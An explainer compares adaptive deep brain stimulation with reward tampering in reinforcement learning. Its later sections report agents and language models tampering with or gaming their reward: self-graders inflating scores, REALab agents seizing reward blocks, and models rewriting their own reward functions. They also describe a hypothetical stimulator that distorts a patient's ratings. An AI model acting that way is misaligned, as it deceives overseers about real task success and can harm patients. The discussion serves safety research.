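# When Changing a Brain Signal Is Treatment and When It Is Reward Tampering

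## Brain stimulators that read the brain, and what reward tampering means

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is a treatment in which electrodes implanted deep in the brain deliver electrical pulses to the tissue around them. Doctors use it most often for Parkinson's disease. DBS is a form of neuromodulation, which means treatment that changes nervous-system activity with electricity, drugs, sound, light or training. Some recent stimulators also record from the tissue they stimulate and adjust their pulses in response. For Parkinson's disease, they usually track beta activity, which is rhythmic brain activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second (hertz, Hz) and is often high in people with the disease.

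Suppose a stimulator lowers a patient's beta activity and the patient moves more easily, while another system produces the same fall in the recorded number but leaves its patient as slow and stiff as before. Only the first patient has been treated, even though the two recordings may look alike.

AI safety researchers study a related problem, called reward tampering, in machines that learn by maximising a score. Such a machine may be able to raise its score by interfering with whatever produces it instead of doing the task. The problem can arise in any learning system rewarded for changing a brain signal. Whether the system treats the patient or tampers with its reward depends on how stimulation leads to reward. Stimulation changes neural activity, a sensor turns that activity into a reading, and a rule turns the reading into a reward. The patient's health depends on the brain and body, regardless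 of the reading. Current commercial stimulators follow fixed rules and do not maximise a reward, so tampering by a learning system in a patient is a possible future risk.

### Fixed and adaptive stimulation

A DBS system has a neurostimulator, which generates the current, and leads, which are thin wires that end in several electrical contacts. For Parkinson's disease, surgeons place the contacts in the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus, two small structures that help control movement. The FDA, the US regulator, first approved this use in 2002 for people who respond to levodopa, the standard drug, but whose symptoms medication does not adequately control, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025).

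In continuous DBS, the clinician sets the stimulation strength and the device keeps it there until someone changes it. But each dose of levodopa takes effect and then wears off, so many patients alternate between "on" periods, when they move fairly well, and "off" periods, when slowness and stiffness return. A current that suits an off period may be too strong an hour later. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) write in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* that too much stimulation for the patient's momentary state can cause dyskinesia (involuntary movements), and too little can make slowness worse.

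Adaptive DBS automatically adjusts the strength of stimulation in response to a sensed signal. On 20 February 2025, the FDA approved a version made by the device company Medtronic, which had sold it in Japan since 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. The approval required no new hardware because Medtronic had already built the feature into its Percept neurostimulators and left it switched off. More than 40,000 people had one of these implants at the time, according to a company figure reported in Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic's adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease*. The figure covers everyone with the implant, whether or not they used adaptive stimulation.

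### What the electrode records

The contacts pick up the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of the many cells near an electrode. It does not isolate the firing of any one neuron, though the two are related. Bayman, Chee and colleagues (2024), in *Subthalamic nucleus synchronization between beta band local field potential and single-unit activity*, averaged the field potential around the moments when single neurons fired. They found stronger beta-range synchrony inside the subthalamic nucleus than in the structures along the electrode's path to it.

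*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) reports on ADAPT-PD, the trial that supported Medtronic's application. The rhythm that clinicians picked out for the device to detect had an average peak of only about two microvolts when patients were off medication. *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier laboratory protocol that generally used 1.5 to 3 volts to stimulate. The pulses are therefore roughly a million times larger than the rhythm.

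Beta activity is worth following because it is related to the severity of a patient's symptoms. Levodopa and DBS both reduce it, and Little and colleagues note that the reduction is proportional to the patient's improvement. Beta activity also changes with symptoms through the day. *Device-embedded accelerometry complements neural signals for tracking parkinsonian motor states* (2026) compared tens of thousands of two-minute recordings, made before the patients' stimulators were switched on, with slowness scores from a wearable sensor. The rhythmic part of beta power in the subthalamic nucleus rose as slowness worsened. Beta activity normally drops just before a person moves, and *Reduced pre-movement subthalamic beta desynchronization marks motor deficit in Parkinson's disease* (2026) found that patients with a smaller drop had worse motor impairment overall.

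The link between beta activity and symptoms is looser than this may suggest. In *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) tie beta activity to slowness, somewhat less to stiffness, and only weakly to tremor. They report that beta activity explains about 17 to 20 per cent of the variation in motor severity between patients. *Beyond beta rhythms* (2025), which pooled recordings from 119 patients, found a correlation of only 0.24 between symptoms and the lower part of the beta band, which explains about 6 per cent of the variation. On either figure, a high reading is a poor guide to which of two patients is more ill. But adaptive DBS needs the signal to rise and fall with one patient's symptoms, not to rank patients, and Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that correlations across a group do not measure that directly. These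 correlations also do not establish that beta activity causes the slowness.

### One pass around the control loop

The Medtronic system in ADAPT-PD works as follows, in the description that Stanslaski and colleagues give.

1. **Sense.** The device samples the voltage from the lead 250 times a second.
2. **Filter and measure.** It splits the signal into its component frequencies and computes the power, or strength, of the rhythm in a band 5 Hz wide around a peak that the clinician has chosen for that patient. One participant had a peak at 16.6 Hz, so the band ran from about 14 to 19 Hz. The device averages the power every tenth of a second.
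3. **Compare.** It checks whether the power lies above or below a threshold, and waits to see that the power stays there for a set time, so that a passing flicker does not change the dose.
4. **Adjust.** It raises, lowers or holds the current, always between a lower and an upper limit set by the clinician.
5. **Repeat.** The new current acts on the tissue, the tissue's activity changes, and the device samples again.

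"Beta" is a slight simplification. The approved device can track any band between 8 and 30 Hz, and nearly a third of the peaks that clinicians selected in ADAPT-PD when patients were off medication were below the beta range.

The clinician chooses between two versions of steps 3 and 4. Write P for the measured power and I for the current.

With a *single threshold*, I goes to the upper limit when P is above the threshold and to the lower limit when P is below it.

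A dual-threshold rule raises I when P is above the upper threshold, lowers it when P is below the lower threshold, and leaves it unchanged when P is between them.

The two modes also differ in speed. In ADAPT-PD, the single-threshold mode ramped from one limit to the other in 250 milliseconds. Its designers wanted it to interrupt bursts of beta activity longer than half a second, which earlier work had linked to symptoms. By default, the dual-threshold mode took two and a half minutes to ramp up and five to ramp down. That is far too slow to respond to a burst, but it suits the gradual rise in beta power as a dose of levodopa wears off. In one participant's 24-hour record, beta power fell overnight and the current fell with it.

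The clinician sets the upper current limit by examining the patient off medication and finding the highest safe current that controls symptoms with few side effects. The lower limit is the weakest current that still controls symptoms on medication. The clinician then uses the brain signal to set the thresholds. In the dual-threshold mode, the signal's average power over 30 seconds at the weaker current becomes the upper threshold, and its average at the stronger current becomes the lower one. The device therefore uses the brain signal to choose a dose, but only within a range the clinician set by examining the patient. That range can be narrow, and it averaged 0.58 milliamps among the patients of Busch and colleagues who stayed on adaptive stimulation.

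### Why this controller has nothing to tamper with

The threshold rule uses beta power to set a dose and is not designed to make beta power as low as possible. In dual-threshold mode, the device reduces the current when the reading falls below the lower threshold, which tends to let beta activity rise again. A device built to minimise beta activity would keep the current up for as long as more current lowered the reading.

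The device also does not learn. Wrong settings stay wrong until a clinician, who can see how the patient moves, changes them. The eight patients in Busch and colleagues' study needed an average of almost eight programming visits each. At the first follow-up, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of 16 brain hemispheres. The clinicians then changed the thresholds when the current failed to follow the signal, and changed the limits when the current followed the signal but the patient still had symptoms.

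A controller of this kind can still go wrong because of an artefact, a part of a recording that does not come from the brain activity being measured. When one of Busch and colleagues' patients walked, movement disturbed the recording, the reading crossed the upper threshold and the current went up. Clinicians who checked this in the clinic attributed the rise mainly to the artefact. Little and colleagues found that switching the stimulation on and off left a voltage spike in the recording. In a few instances, enough of the spike leaked through the filter for the stimulator to trigger itself with no rise in beta activity. The result resembled continuous DBS, which is safe but loses any benefit of adapting. This was an ordinary fault rather than tampering, even though the stimulator was changing its own input in a way nobody intended, because no reward depended on the reading and no learning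 process favoured the error. The researchers removed the fault by lowering the voltage, raising the threshold or changing the contact.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent (any system that selects actions) acts on its surroundings and receives a number called a reward. The reward function is the rule that turns measurements into this number. The agent learns which actions bring the largest total reward over time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent learns by trial and error to push diamonds into the goal area, because each one there increases the reward.

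The designer has to build an agent that is good at getting reward and also make sure that getting reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives.

Suppose such an agent controls a stimulator by choosing the current. The simplest reward function would be minus the measured beta power, so a lower reading would give a higher reward. The intended reward would reflect how well the patient moves, but the device has no sensor for that. Unlike the threshold rule, this agent always has an incentive to lower the reading. It would receive the same reward for a given drop whether the tissue had changed or the recording had been disturbed.

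Loosely, reward tampering is when an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. They distinguish tampering from gaming a badly specified reward function, where the agent collects unintended reward without interfering with the reward process. Writing in 2021, they thought that learning agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and they expected the problem to grow as agents became more capable.

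In the car example, driving and corrupting a GPS receiver are plainly separate acts. Treating a patient with a stimulator and influencing its reward signal are not, because the stimulator sends current through the same lead it records from, into the same tissue, and successful treatment may well change the reading too. An agent that influences its own reward signal may therefore be delivering good therapy, so whether it is tampering depends on whether the influence is "inappropriate".

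### Signals, endpoints and outcomes

A measurement can do several jobs in a treatment, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

An **in-loop signal** is the measurement that a controller reads and acts on, or is rewarded for. In the Medtronic system it is the power in the patient's 5 Hz band.

A **surrogate endpoint** is a measurement that a trial uses in place of a clinical outcome. If a company tested a new stimulator and declared success because average beta power fell by a third, without checking how well patients moved, beta power would be the surrogate endpoint. A signal can be good enough for adjusting the current from minute to minute but not for judging whether the treatment works, which demands stronger evidence.

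A **clinical outcome** is how a patient feels, functions or survives. Medtronic's overview *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* (2026) reports that participants in the ADAPT-PD trial recorded their state in a diary every 30 minutes, around the clock, for at least three days, and that the trial's main measure was the time they spent "on" without troublesome dyskinesia. The stimulator had no access to the diary, so an artefact in the signal it sensed could change the current but could not directly change the entries.

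## Three ways to lower a brain reading, and which count as tampering

The loose definition of reward tampering depends on the word "inappropriate", which Everitt and colleagues replace with conditions that a designer can write down. In their account, an agent may be able to interfere with the reward function, the sensor input to that function, or a person's corrections to it, so they define tampering separately for the reward function and for its input.

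### What the definitions leave to the designer

Designers who install a reward function usually assume that the agent will not interfere with the function's source code or the feedback that people use to train it. While these assumptions hold, the designers can hope that the function matches the one they intended, or will come to match it. **Reward-function tampering** means influencing the function by violating one of these assumptions.

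Everitt and colleagues illustrate this by adding two squares to their grid of rocks and diamonds. One square stores the reward for a diamond and the other stores the reward for a rock. The agent can flip either square's value between +1 and −1 by standing on it. At first, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a user corrects it if the agent walks by. An agent that maximises its observed reward sets both values to +1 and then collects all the rocks and diamonds.

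**Input tampering** changes how the reward function's input relates to the facts that matter to the task, which Everitt and colleagues call task-relevant features. Some changes in this relation are harmless. For example, a robot's designers expect it to turn its head and see a different part of the room. The agent tampers with the input when it pushes the relation beyond its "intended range of variation". In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts the pictures. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the world as a whole hasn't changed. But the image no longer matches the number of diamonds in the goal area, which is the fact the designers care about.

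Both definitions depend on what the designers intended. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, and the reward in each state. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from such a list, because the squares that store the payments are just part of the state. Without further explanation, a reader would see a game in which stepping on certain squares makes rocks valuable, and would conclude that an agent that steps on them plays well. It is tampering only because the designers regard those squares as the reward function and wanted the agent to leave them alone. Input tampering also depends on their intent, since the list does not specify which features matter to the task or how far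 the input may drift from them.

The remaining possibility is gaming, in which the agent leaves the reward process alone. Everitt and colleagues do not use the term quite consistently. They exclude gaming from tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming". The two statements are compatible if "gaming" has a broad sense, which covers any unintended reward, and a narrow sense, which requires the reward process to be intact and so excludes tampering.

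### A causal diagram for a stimulator

For a stimulator whose agent earns more reward when the reading falls, the arrows from cause to effect run as follows:

- action → activity that drives the illness → sensor reading → reward
- action → other neural activity → sensor reading → reward
- action → artefact → sensor reading → reward
- action → activity that drives the illness → clinical outcome

Everitt and colleagues use diagrams like this one to look for instrumental goals, which are events an agent has reason to cause because they raise its observed reward. An event can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a chain of arrows from the agent's action to its reward. Both kinds of neural activity lie on such a chain, and so does the artefact.

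No arrow leads from the clinical outcome to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal of making the patient better. If the patient improves, it is because the agent lowered the harmful activity in order to lower the reading.

An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. If stimulation in some patient cannot reach the other neural activity, the agent cannot exploit it, even if the diagram includes that path. The diagram also leaves out the drop in beta activity before a movement. A fuller version would have an arrow from movement to later readings, and the agent might then gain by getting the patient to move more.

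### Four routes to the same reward

Now put invented numbers on the diagram. Let D be the activity that drives the symptoms, U the other activity in the same frequency band and E the artefact. Then:

reading = D + U + E

reward = −reading

symptom score = 10 + 3D

A higher score means worse symptoms, and the 10 represents symptoms that stimulation cannot affect. The power in real recordings does not add up this neatly, and researchers disagree about whether any part of beta activity should be called D.

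| What the agent does | D | U | E | Reading | Reward | Symptom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the start) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 28 |
| Lowers D by 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 16 |
| Lowers U by 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 28 |
| Sets E to −4 | 6 | 4 | −4 | 6 | −6 | 28 |
| Lowers D by 1 and U by 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 25 |

Every action in the table raises the reward by 4. The symptom score falls by 12 when the whole drop comes from D, falls by 3 in the mixed case, and doesn't change in the others. The patient could also get worse. If D rises by 1 while U falls by 4 and E goes to −1, the reading still falls to 6, but the score rises to 31.

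In the mixed case, a single act can be both treatment and tampering. Suppose each step up in current lowers D by 0.5 and U by 1.5. Two steps produce the last row of the table, and a quarter of the fall in the reading is therapy. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, found a similar mixture in software. They trained language models to do a task and then grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. One model, Mistral-7B, kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

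The agent has no preference among the four actions unless one can lower the reading further than the others. Suppose safe stimulation cannot bring D below 2 and does not affect U, so real treatment earns at most −6. If the agent can also earn 0 by producing an artefact that takes the reading to 0, it will choose the artefact once it has learned both options.

Africa and Ting prove a general version of this. The reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1. Honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1, and some manipulation is always available and always earns 1. The agent discounts future reward by a factor γ (below 1) per step. Manipulating at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Doing honest work once and then manipulating forever is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Starting with even one honest step therefore lowers the agent's total by at least 1 − r. The proof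 assumes that a perfect manipulation is always available, which might not be true for a stimulator with tight limits on its current.

### Which label fits

Setting E to −4 is input tampering. It changes nothing in the brain, and −4 is far outside the intended range if the designers expected electrical noise to move E between −0.5 and 0.5.

Lowering U is harder to classify, because the lower reading accurately reflects lower brain activity. Whether it counts as tampering depends on which feature the designers considered relevant to the task.

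Suppose the designers specified lower beta activity as a whole, D + U, as the target. The reading is then beta activity plus E. When the agent lowers U, beta activity falls from 10 to 6 and E stays at 0, so the reward function receives accurate information. This counts as gaming because the designers wanted a healthier patient, but the target they specified rewards a change that does the patient no good.

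Suppose instead that they meant the reading to report the illness, so that D was the only relevant feature. The reading is D plus an offset, U + E, which starts at 4. Lowering U by 4 brings the offset to 0, and so does setting E to −4. After either action, a D of 6 gives a reading of 6 instead of 10. Both do the same damage for someone who wants to know D, so if one is input tampering, the other is too.

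This assumes that a U of 0 lies outside the range the designers allowed for, which is true if U normally varies between 2 and 5. But an agent could hold U at 2 all day and collect 2 more units of reward than it did at the start without leaving that range. This would not be tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, even though the reading would make the patient's condition look better than it was.

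Lowering U can also be the goal itself, in which case it is neither gaming nor tampering. A physiologist who wants to learn what beta activity does might build a device to suppress it, whatever its source, and would count a fall in U as success. Stuart Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) makes the same point about "wireheading", an older and looser word for tampering. He imagines an AI that earns reward when a human tester presses a button to approve its behaviour, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading, but if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector whom the AI's owners want out of the way, they wanted the button pressed all along and the trick serves their goal.

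So the designers' stated goal determines whether a change counts as treatment or tampering, provided they state it before anything goes wrong and in terms of the brain or the patient. A designer who wrote only "Reward = −reading" could later choose whichever label was convenient, because that formula is compatible with all three goals.

Some writers would draw the line elsewhere. In Africa and Ting's formal test, an action is task-focused if it affects what the reward function observes only by changing the state of the world. Neural activity is part of that state, so lowering U would pass their test even if the designers cared only about D. Counting U as part of the measuring apparatus would reverse this result, but that amounts to deciding that only D matters. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* also leans towards calling it gaming, because it associates tampering with not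 caring about the real world and gaming with caring about it in the wrong way, and U is part of the real world.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates two assumptions that designers make about feedback, that it accurately represents what they want and that it is secure, meaning it reaches the agent without corruption. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, and tampering exploits insecure feedback. This distinction is helpful, but it does not decide the case of U. While U stays at 4, the reading ranks every value of D correctly, and it misleads only once the agent moves U, which suggests a security failure. But one could equally say that the reward function was inaccurate from the start, because it penalised activity unrelated to the illness.

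### What each label implies for a remedy

The label affects which fix is appropriate. Africa and Ting argue that ordinary misspecification requires a better reward, while manipulation of the measurement requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes revising what the agent earns reward for from fixing bugs or missing constraints in its environment, but calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints together specify a task.

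Suppose engineers learn to measure U separately and subtract it, so that the reward becomes −(reading − U). The starting reward is then −6. Lowering D by 4 raises it to −2, and lowering U leaves it at −6. The mixed action earns −5, a gain of 1 that matches the fall in D. But subtracting U doesn't correct for the artefact, so setting E to −4 still earns −2, as much as the real treatment does.

Suppose the designers keep the original reward and repair the sensor, so that E always stays at 0. Producing the artefact no longer raises the reward, but lowering U raises it as much as before. A team that had labelled the U problem a sensor fault could spend a long time improving an amplifier that was working correctly. If the designers meant the reading as a gauge of D, they could instead forbid the stimulation settings that change U, which would protect the gauge without changing the reward. The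 physiologist who wants less beta activity from any source needs to fix only the artefact. Everitt and colleagues' remedies mostly change what the agent optimises, so that it has no incentive to tamper.

### Where the reward process begins

An agent can tamper only with something that belongs to the reward process, and researchers have long had trouble saying where that process starts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) observes that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, must be computed somewhere, perhaps in a sensor or a set of transistors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists what an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model uses, the model's code, and the machine register that holds the result.

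In a stimulator, the sensor sits inside the tissue being treated. The reward process might begin at the amplifier, at the metal contact, or in the cells around the contact. Quieting those cells is tampering if they count as part of the sensor, but it may be treatment if they count as part of the patient.

Armstrong's follow-up post, *Defining AI wireheading*, proposes a test based on size. He imagines an AI with the task of raising air pressure. It could seize the world's barometers and make them read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. He counts both as wireheading, even though the pressure under the domes is real. If the AI fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is terrible, but he does not call it wireheading, because the AI has changed what the barometers were meant to measure. By his definition, an agent wireheads when it manipulates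 a narrow channel meant to measure its goal instead of moving towards that goal, and the channel then fails to measure it.

A stimulator could build something like a dome by suppressing beta activity only in a thin shell of tissue around the contact, leaving the rest of the motor circuit unchanged. Armstrong notes that domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet, so there must be ambiguous cases in between. A commenter on his post objects that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. But a stimulator could still produce the equivalent of one, because current spreads gradually through tissue and a clinician's safety limit can stop it at any point.

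Armstrong's test and the definition from Everitt and colleagues can also give different results. Suppose U is a harmless rhythm as widespread as D, and the designers wanted the reading to measure D. Suppressing U would change a large part of the brain, so it is hard to describe as manipulating a narrow channel, but it would still move the reading's relation to D outside the intended range. When a remedy has to protect that relation, the definition from Everitt and colleagues is more useful because the size of U doesn't matter.

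Even when the boundary between treatment and tampering is well drawn, a legitimate action can also affect the feedback. Kumar and colleagues describe a digital assistant that learns from a user survey. Enlarging the text on the user's screen mostly just changes the screen, but it may also make parts of the survey harder to notice, which changes the feedback. Similarly, if a patient keeps a symptom diary, stimulation that steadies their hand is good treatment, but it may also change which entries they manage to fill in.

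Designers cannot leave the agent to find the boundary itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that has to work out from its rewards what people want. It may conclude that people wanted the reward signal itself to be sent, and no observation can refute this. An agent that had only ever lowered D would have the same problem, because its experience would fit "reduce D", "reduce beta activity" and "reduce the number" equally well, and more of the same experience would not help it choose.

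### When stimulation changes the judge

So far the reward function has stayed fixed. But designers often train a reward function on people's judgements, and a brain stimulator might affect those judgements as well as the symptoms. Everitt and colleagues mention a related hypothesis that social media algorithms may influence users' emotional states to generate more "likes".

In a hypothetical version for a stimulator, the system refits its reward function once a month to the patient's own symptom ratings. At the start, the reading is 10 and the true symptom score is 28. Stimulation leaves D, U and E unchanged but makes the patient care less about being slow, so the patient reports a score of 16. In the invented example, a score of 16 went with a reading of 6, so the refitted function now gives a reward of −6 for a reading of 10. The agent's reward has risen by 4, from −10 to −6, with no change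 in the reading.

This is reward-function tampering because the designers relied on the ratings to reflect how well the patient moved, and the agent made the ratings unreliable. The clinician's judgement could also become unreliable, without any current reaching the clinician's brain, if a patient who seemed content persuaded the clinician to approve settings that were not working.

The label depends on how the system uses the ratings. If they feed straight into a fixed reward function, distorting them is input tampering. Kumar and colleagues argue that corrupting a function is no different from corrupting its output at every step, as long as the agent receives the same feedback. The practical difference is how long the error lasts. One distorted rating affects one day's reward, while a function refitted to distorted ratings can keep giving too much reward after the effect on the patient's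 judgement has worn off.

We can call a judgement distorted only if we have an undistorted one to compare it with. For their digital assistant, Kumar and colleagues use the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. For a patient, the equivalent would be the standards they held before stimulation began. This works tolerably well when the symptom is slowness, but much less well when low mood is itself the illness.

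### Whether tampering requires intent

These definitions of tampering do not require a purpose, although the word suggests one. Everitt and colleagues require only that the agent can cause an event and that the event increases its reward. They leave open whether an agent would need advanced causal reasoning to exploit this. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions the feedback depends on.

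They therefore measure the corruption itself. In REALab, their simulated test environment, the agent reads its reward from the distance between two blocks, which it can push or carry. The researchers compare the value written to the blocks with the value the agent reads. One agent, trained on immediate reward, went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect. Another, which learned from advice about the value of each action, collected apples until it happened to come close to a block, then picked the block up. Neither result requires assuming that the agent had a plan.

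An agent may also tamper when tampering is not its best strategy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments in which agents could earn reward by relieving a "need" signal, up to a fixed total. Agents trained with a standard learning algorithm relieved the need and left the task unsolved, even though solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment that trained language models in a series of environments that were progressively easier to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in less than one per cent of cases in the environments held out from training, and the review cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally. The result updates the 2021 judgement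 that learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, though rewriting code is very different from manipulating a brain recording.

Reward tampering seems to require a process that favours an action because of the reward it brings. No such process led the stimulator to trigger itself with its own voltage spike, so that was an ordinary fault. The process need not be learning inside the device, since Everitt and colleagues count anything that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement learning agent. For example, an engineer might try fifty settings on a stimulator with fixed rules and keep the one with the lowest average reading. If an artefact made that reading the lowest, the search has selected for a false reading, just as a learning agent might, even though the engineer never intended it.

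One can test for such a process by making the reward independent of the measurement. Africa and Ting did this with their self-grading models. In one condition, the model's grade for its own summary was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external score set the reward. The grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the first condition and by about 0.55 in the second. Over half of the inflation was therefore overconfidence, and the remaining 0.37 came from the reward. They tested only two fairly small models, but the method would carry over to a simulated stimulator. Engineers could train a second controller whose reward does not depend on the reading and see whether the artefact appears as often.

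## Readings that change while the brain does not

In the invented example, the artefact was a single quantity, E, that an agent could set directly. Artefacts in a real implant have several sources, including the stimulator.

### How interference gets into the recording

The pulses are much larger than the brain signal, so an implant can reduce their interference by recording from the two contacts on either side of the stimulating one and subtracting one signal from the other. *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces* (Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement. A pulse reaches both contacts at about the same strength and mostly cancels, while activity in the nearby tissue differs between them and so remains in the recording. The pulse would cancel completely only if the two contacts had the same impedance (opposition to current). Across 14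 patients, the typical mismatch was 15 to 20 per cent, so some interference gets through.

An amplifier can also saturate when the incoming voltage exceeds its range, and it then stops following the brain signal. Feldmann, Lofredi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward therapeutic electrophysiology*, warn that excess stimulation artefact of this kind can distort the recording or falsely trigger an adaptive stimulator. In their own study, they kept the current at about half the level at which such effects would begin if the contacts were badly mismatched.

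The heartbeat can also contaminate the recording. The neurostimulator usually sits in the chest, where the heartbeat's voltage is roughly a thousand times that of the brain signal and can leak in through the device's metal case. Ansó and colleagues saw the heartbeat in deep brain recordings whenever the stimulation circuit was on, even at zero current. The heartbeat signal shrank when the device actively drove the charge back after each pulse instead of letting it drain away, but this uses more battery power. Movement can disturb the recording too, as it did when one of Busch and colleagues' patients walked. Koeglsperger and colleagues note that current implants have only basic protections, such as smoothing and a waiting period after each change, which do too little against movement.

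Aliasing occurs when sampling makes a fast wave look like a slower one. A device that samples 250 times a second cannot distinguish a 270 Hz wave from a 20 Hz one, because the faster wave completes exactly one extra cycle between samples, so both produce the same samples. Stimulation at 135 Hz has a component at 270 Hz, which will appear as beta activity at 20 Hz unless a filter removes it before sampling.

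These problems are common. Feldmann and colleagues recorded from both sides of the brain in ten patients and had to discard six of the 20 recordings because of heartbeat artefact or aliased stimulation.

### A stimulator that triggers itself

The artefact is hardest to manage when the current changes quickly. Ansó and colleagues tested a fast single-threshold rule in Parkinson's patients with Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research implant. The current rose from zero to its full clinical level in 200 to 300 milliseconds. Each ramp left a brief disturbance of more than 50 microvolts in the recording, over ten times the size of the rhythm the device was supposed to detect.

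A change in current shifts the electrical charge on the contacts. Because the two recording contacts don't match, their voltages settle at slightly different speeds, and the amplifier picks up the difference as a slow wave. This sudden shift spreads power across many frequencies, including the beta band. The filter that isolates beta activity then "rings", or keeps oscillating, for a fraction of a second, and its output looks like a real burst.

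The result is a loop:

1. Beta power crosses the threshold and the current ramps up.
2. The ramp leaves a transient, which the detector counts as beta power.
3. The transient settles, the measured power falls and the current ramps down.
4. The downward ramp leaves another transient, which crosses the threshold and starts the cycle again.

In every patient who went from zero to full current this way, the detector's reading rose and fell in time with the ramps, whatever the brain was doing. The team then produced similar transients by switching a second device on and off in salt water and in a circuit of resistors and capacitors.

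Earlier laboratory experiments with fast adaptive stimulation had mostly avoided the problem because they used an external amplifier without the input filter that implants need for safety. That filter largely determines how long the transient lasts.

Ignoring the detector for at least 700 milliseconds after each change in current broke the loop, but the next real burst can arrive within about 500 milliseconds, so the device missed bursts it should have treated. The team therefore changed several settings at once for one 72-year-old man.

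| Setting | Self-triggering version | Revised version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocks activity below | 0.85 Hz | 8.6 Hz | Transient settles sooner, beta still passes |
| Length of recording analysed at a time | About 510 ms | 256 ms | Each transient affects fewer readings |
| Change in current | 0 mA to full clinical level | 2 to 2.6 mA | Transient is smaller |
| Pause after a change | 700 ms or more needed | 550 ms | Detector recovers in time for more bursts |

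In a representative ten-second recording, the current now changed at irregular moments and the ramps no longer triggered one another. Ansó and colleagues take this as evidence that the patient's physiology was driving the device. This shows the fix is feasible, but a short recording from one patient can't establish how reliable it is or whether the patient benefits. The fix also limited the controller, which could now move the current by only 0.6 milliamps. The problem is easier to avoid in slower systems because their signal changes over minutes, so a pause as long as the ramp can be enough.

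### A stimulator stuck at its lower limit

A low reading can also cause trouble. In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (September 2026), a man with Parkinson's disease writes that for several weeks his stimulator kept dropping to its lower limit because it was not picking up a strong enough beta signal. That setting suited him when he slept but was too weak for the day. He became slower, slurred his speech, shuffled and froze more often, and fell a few times. The device didn't let him make small adjustments himself, so he switched back to continuous DBS.

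This is a single report without published recordings. The sensor may have missed beta activity, or his beta activity may have been low while his symptoms were bad. He suspects that movement and medication can both suppress the signal. In either case, it was a control failure, not tampering.

### Activity at half the stimulation frequency

Dismissing every odd signal as an artefact would also be a mistake. During DBS at 130 Hz, some recordings contain a narrow peak at exactly 65 Hz. The peak may come from neurons responding in step with every second pulse, which physiologists call 1:2 entrainment, or from the electronics. The answer matters in practice because, as Koeglsperger and colleagues report, researchers have already used this activity to control adaptive DBS.

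*1:2 entrainment is not a device-induced artefact, except when it is* (Sermon, Benjaber and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-stage test. The first stage is to change the brain's state while leaving the electronics alone. If the peak comes and goes with medication or sleep, the brain must be involved. The peak's location and its response to the current also help identify its source. In one patient with stimulation in the globus pallidus, the peak appeared in the motor cortex but not beside the stimulating electrode, where leakage should be strongest. In some recordings, it disappeared at higher currents, when a simple leak should have grown.

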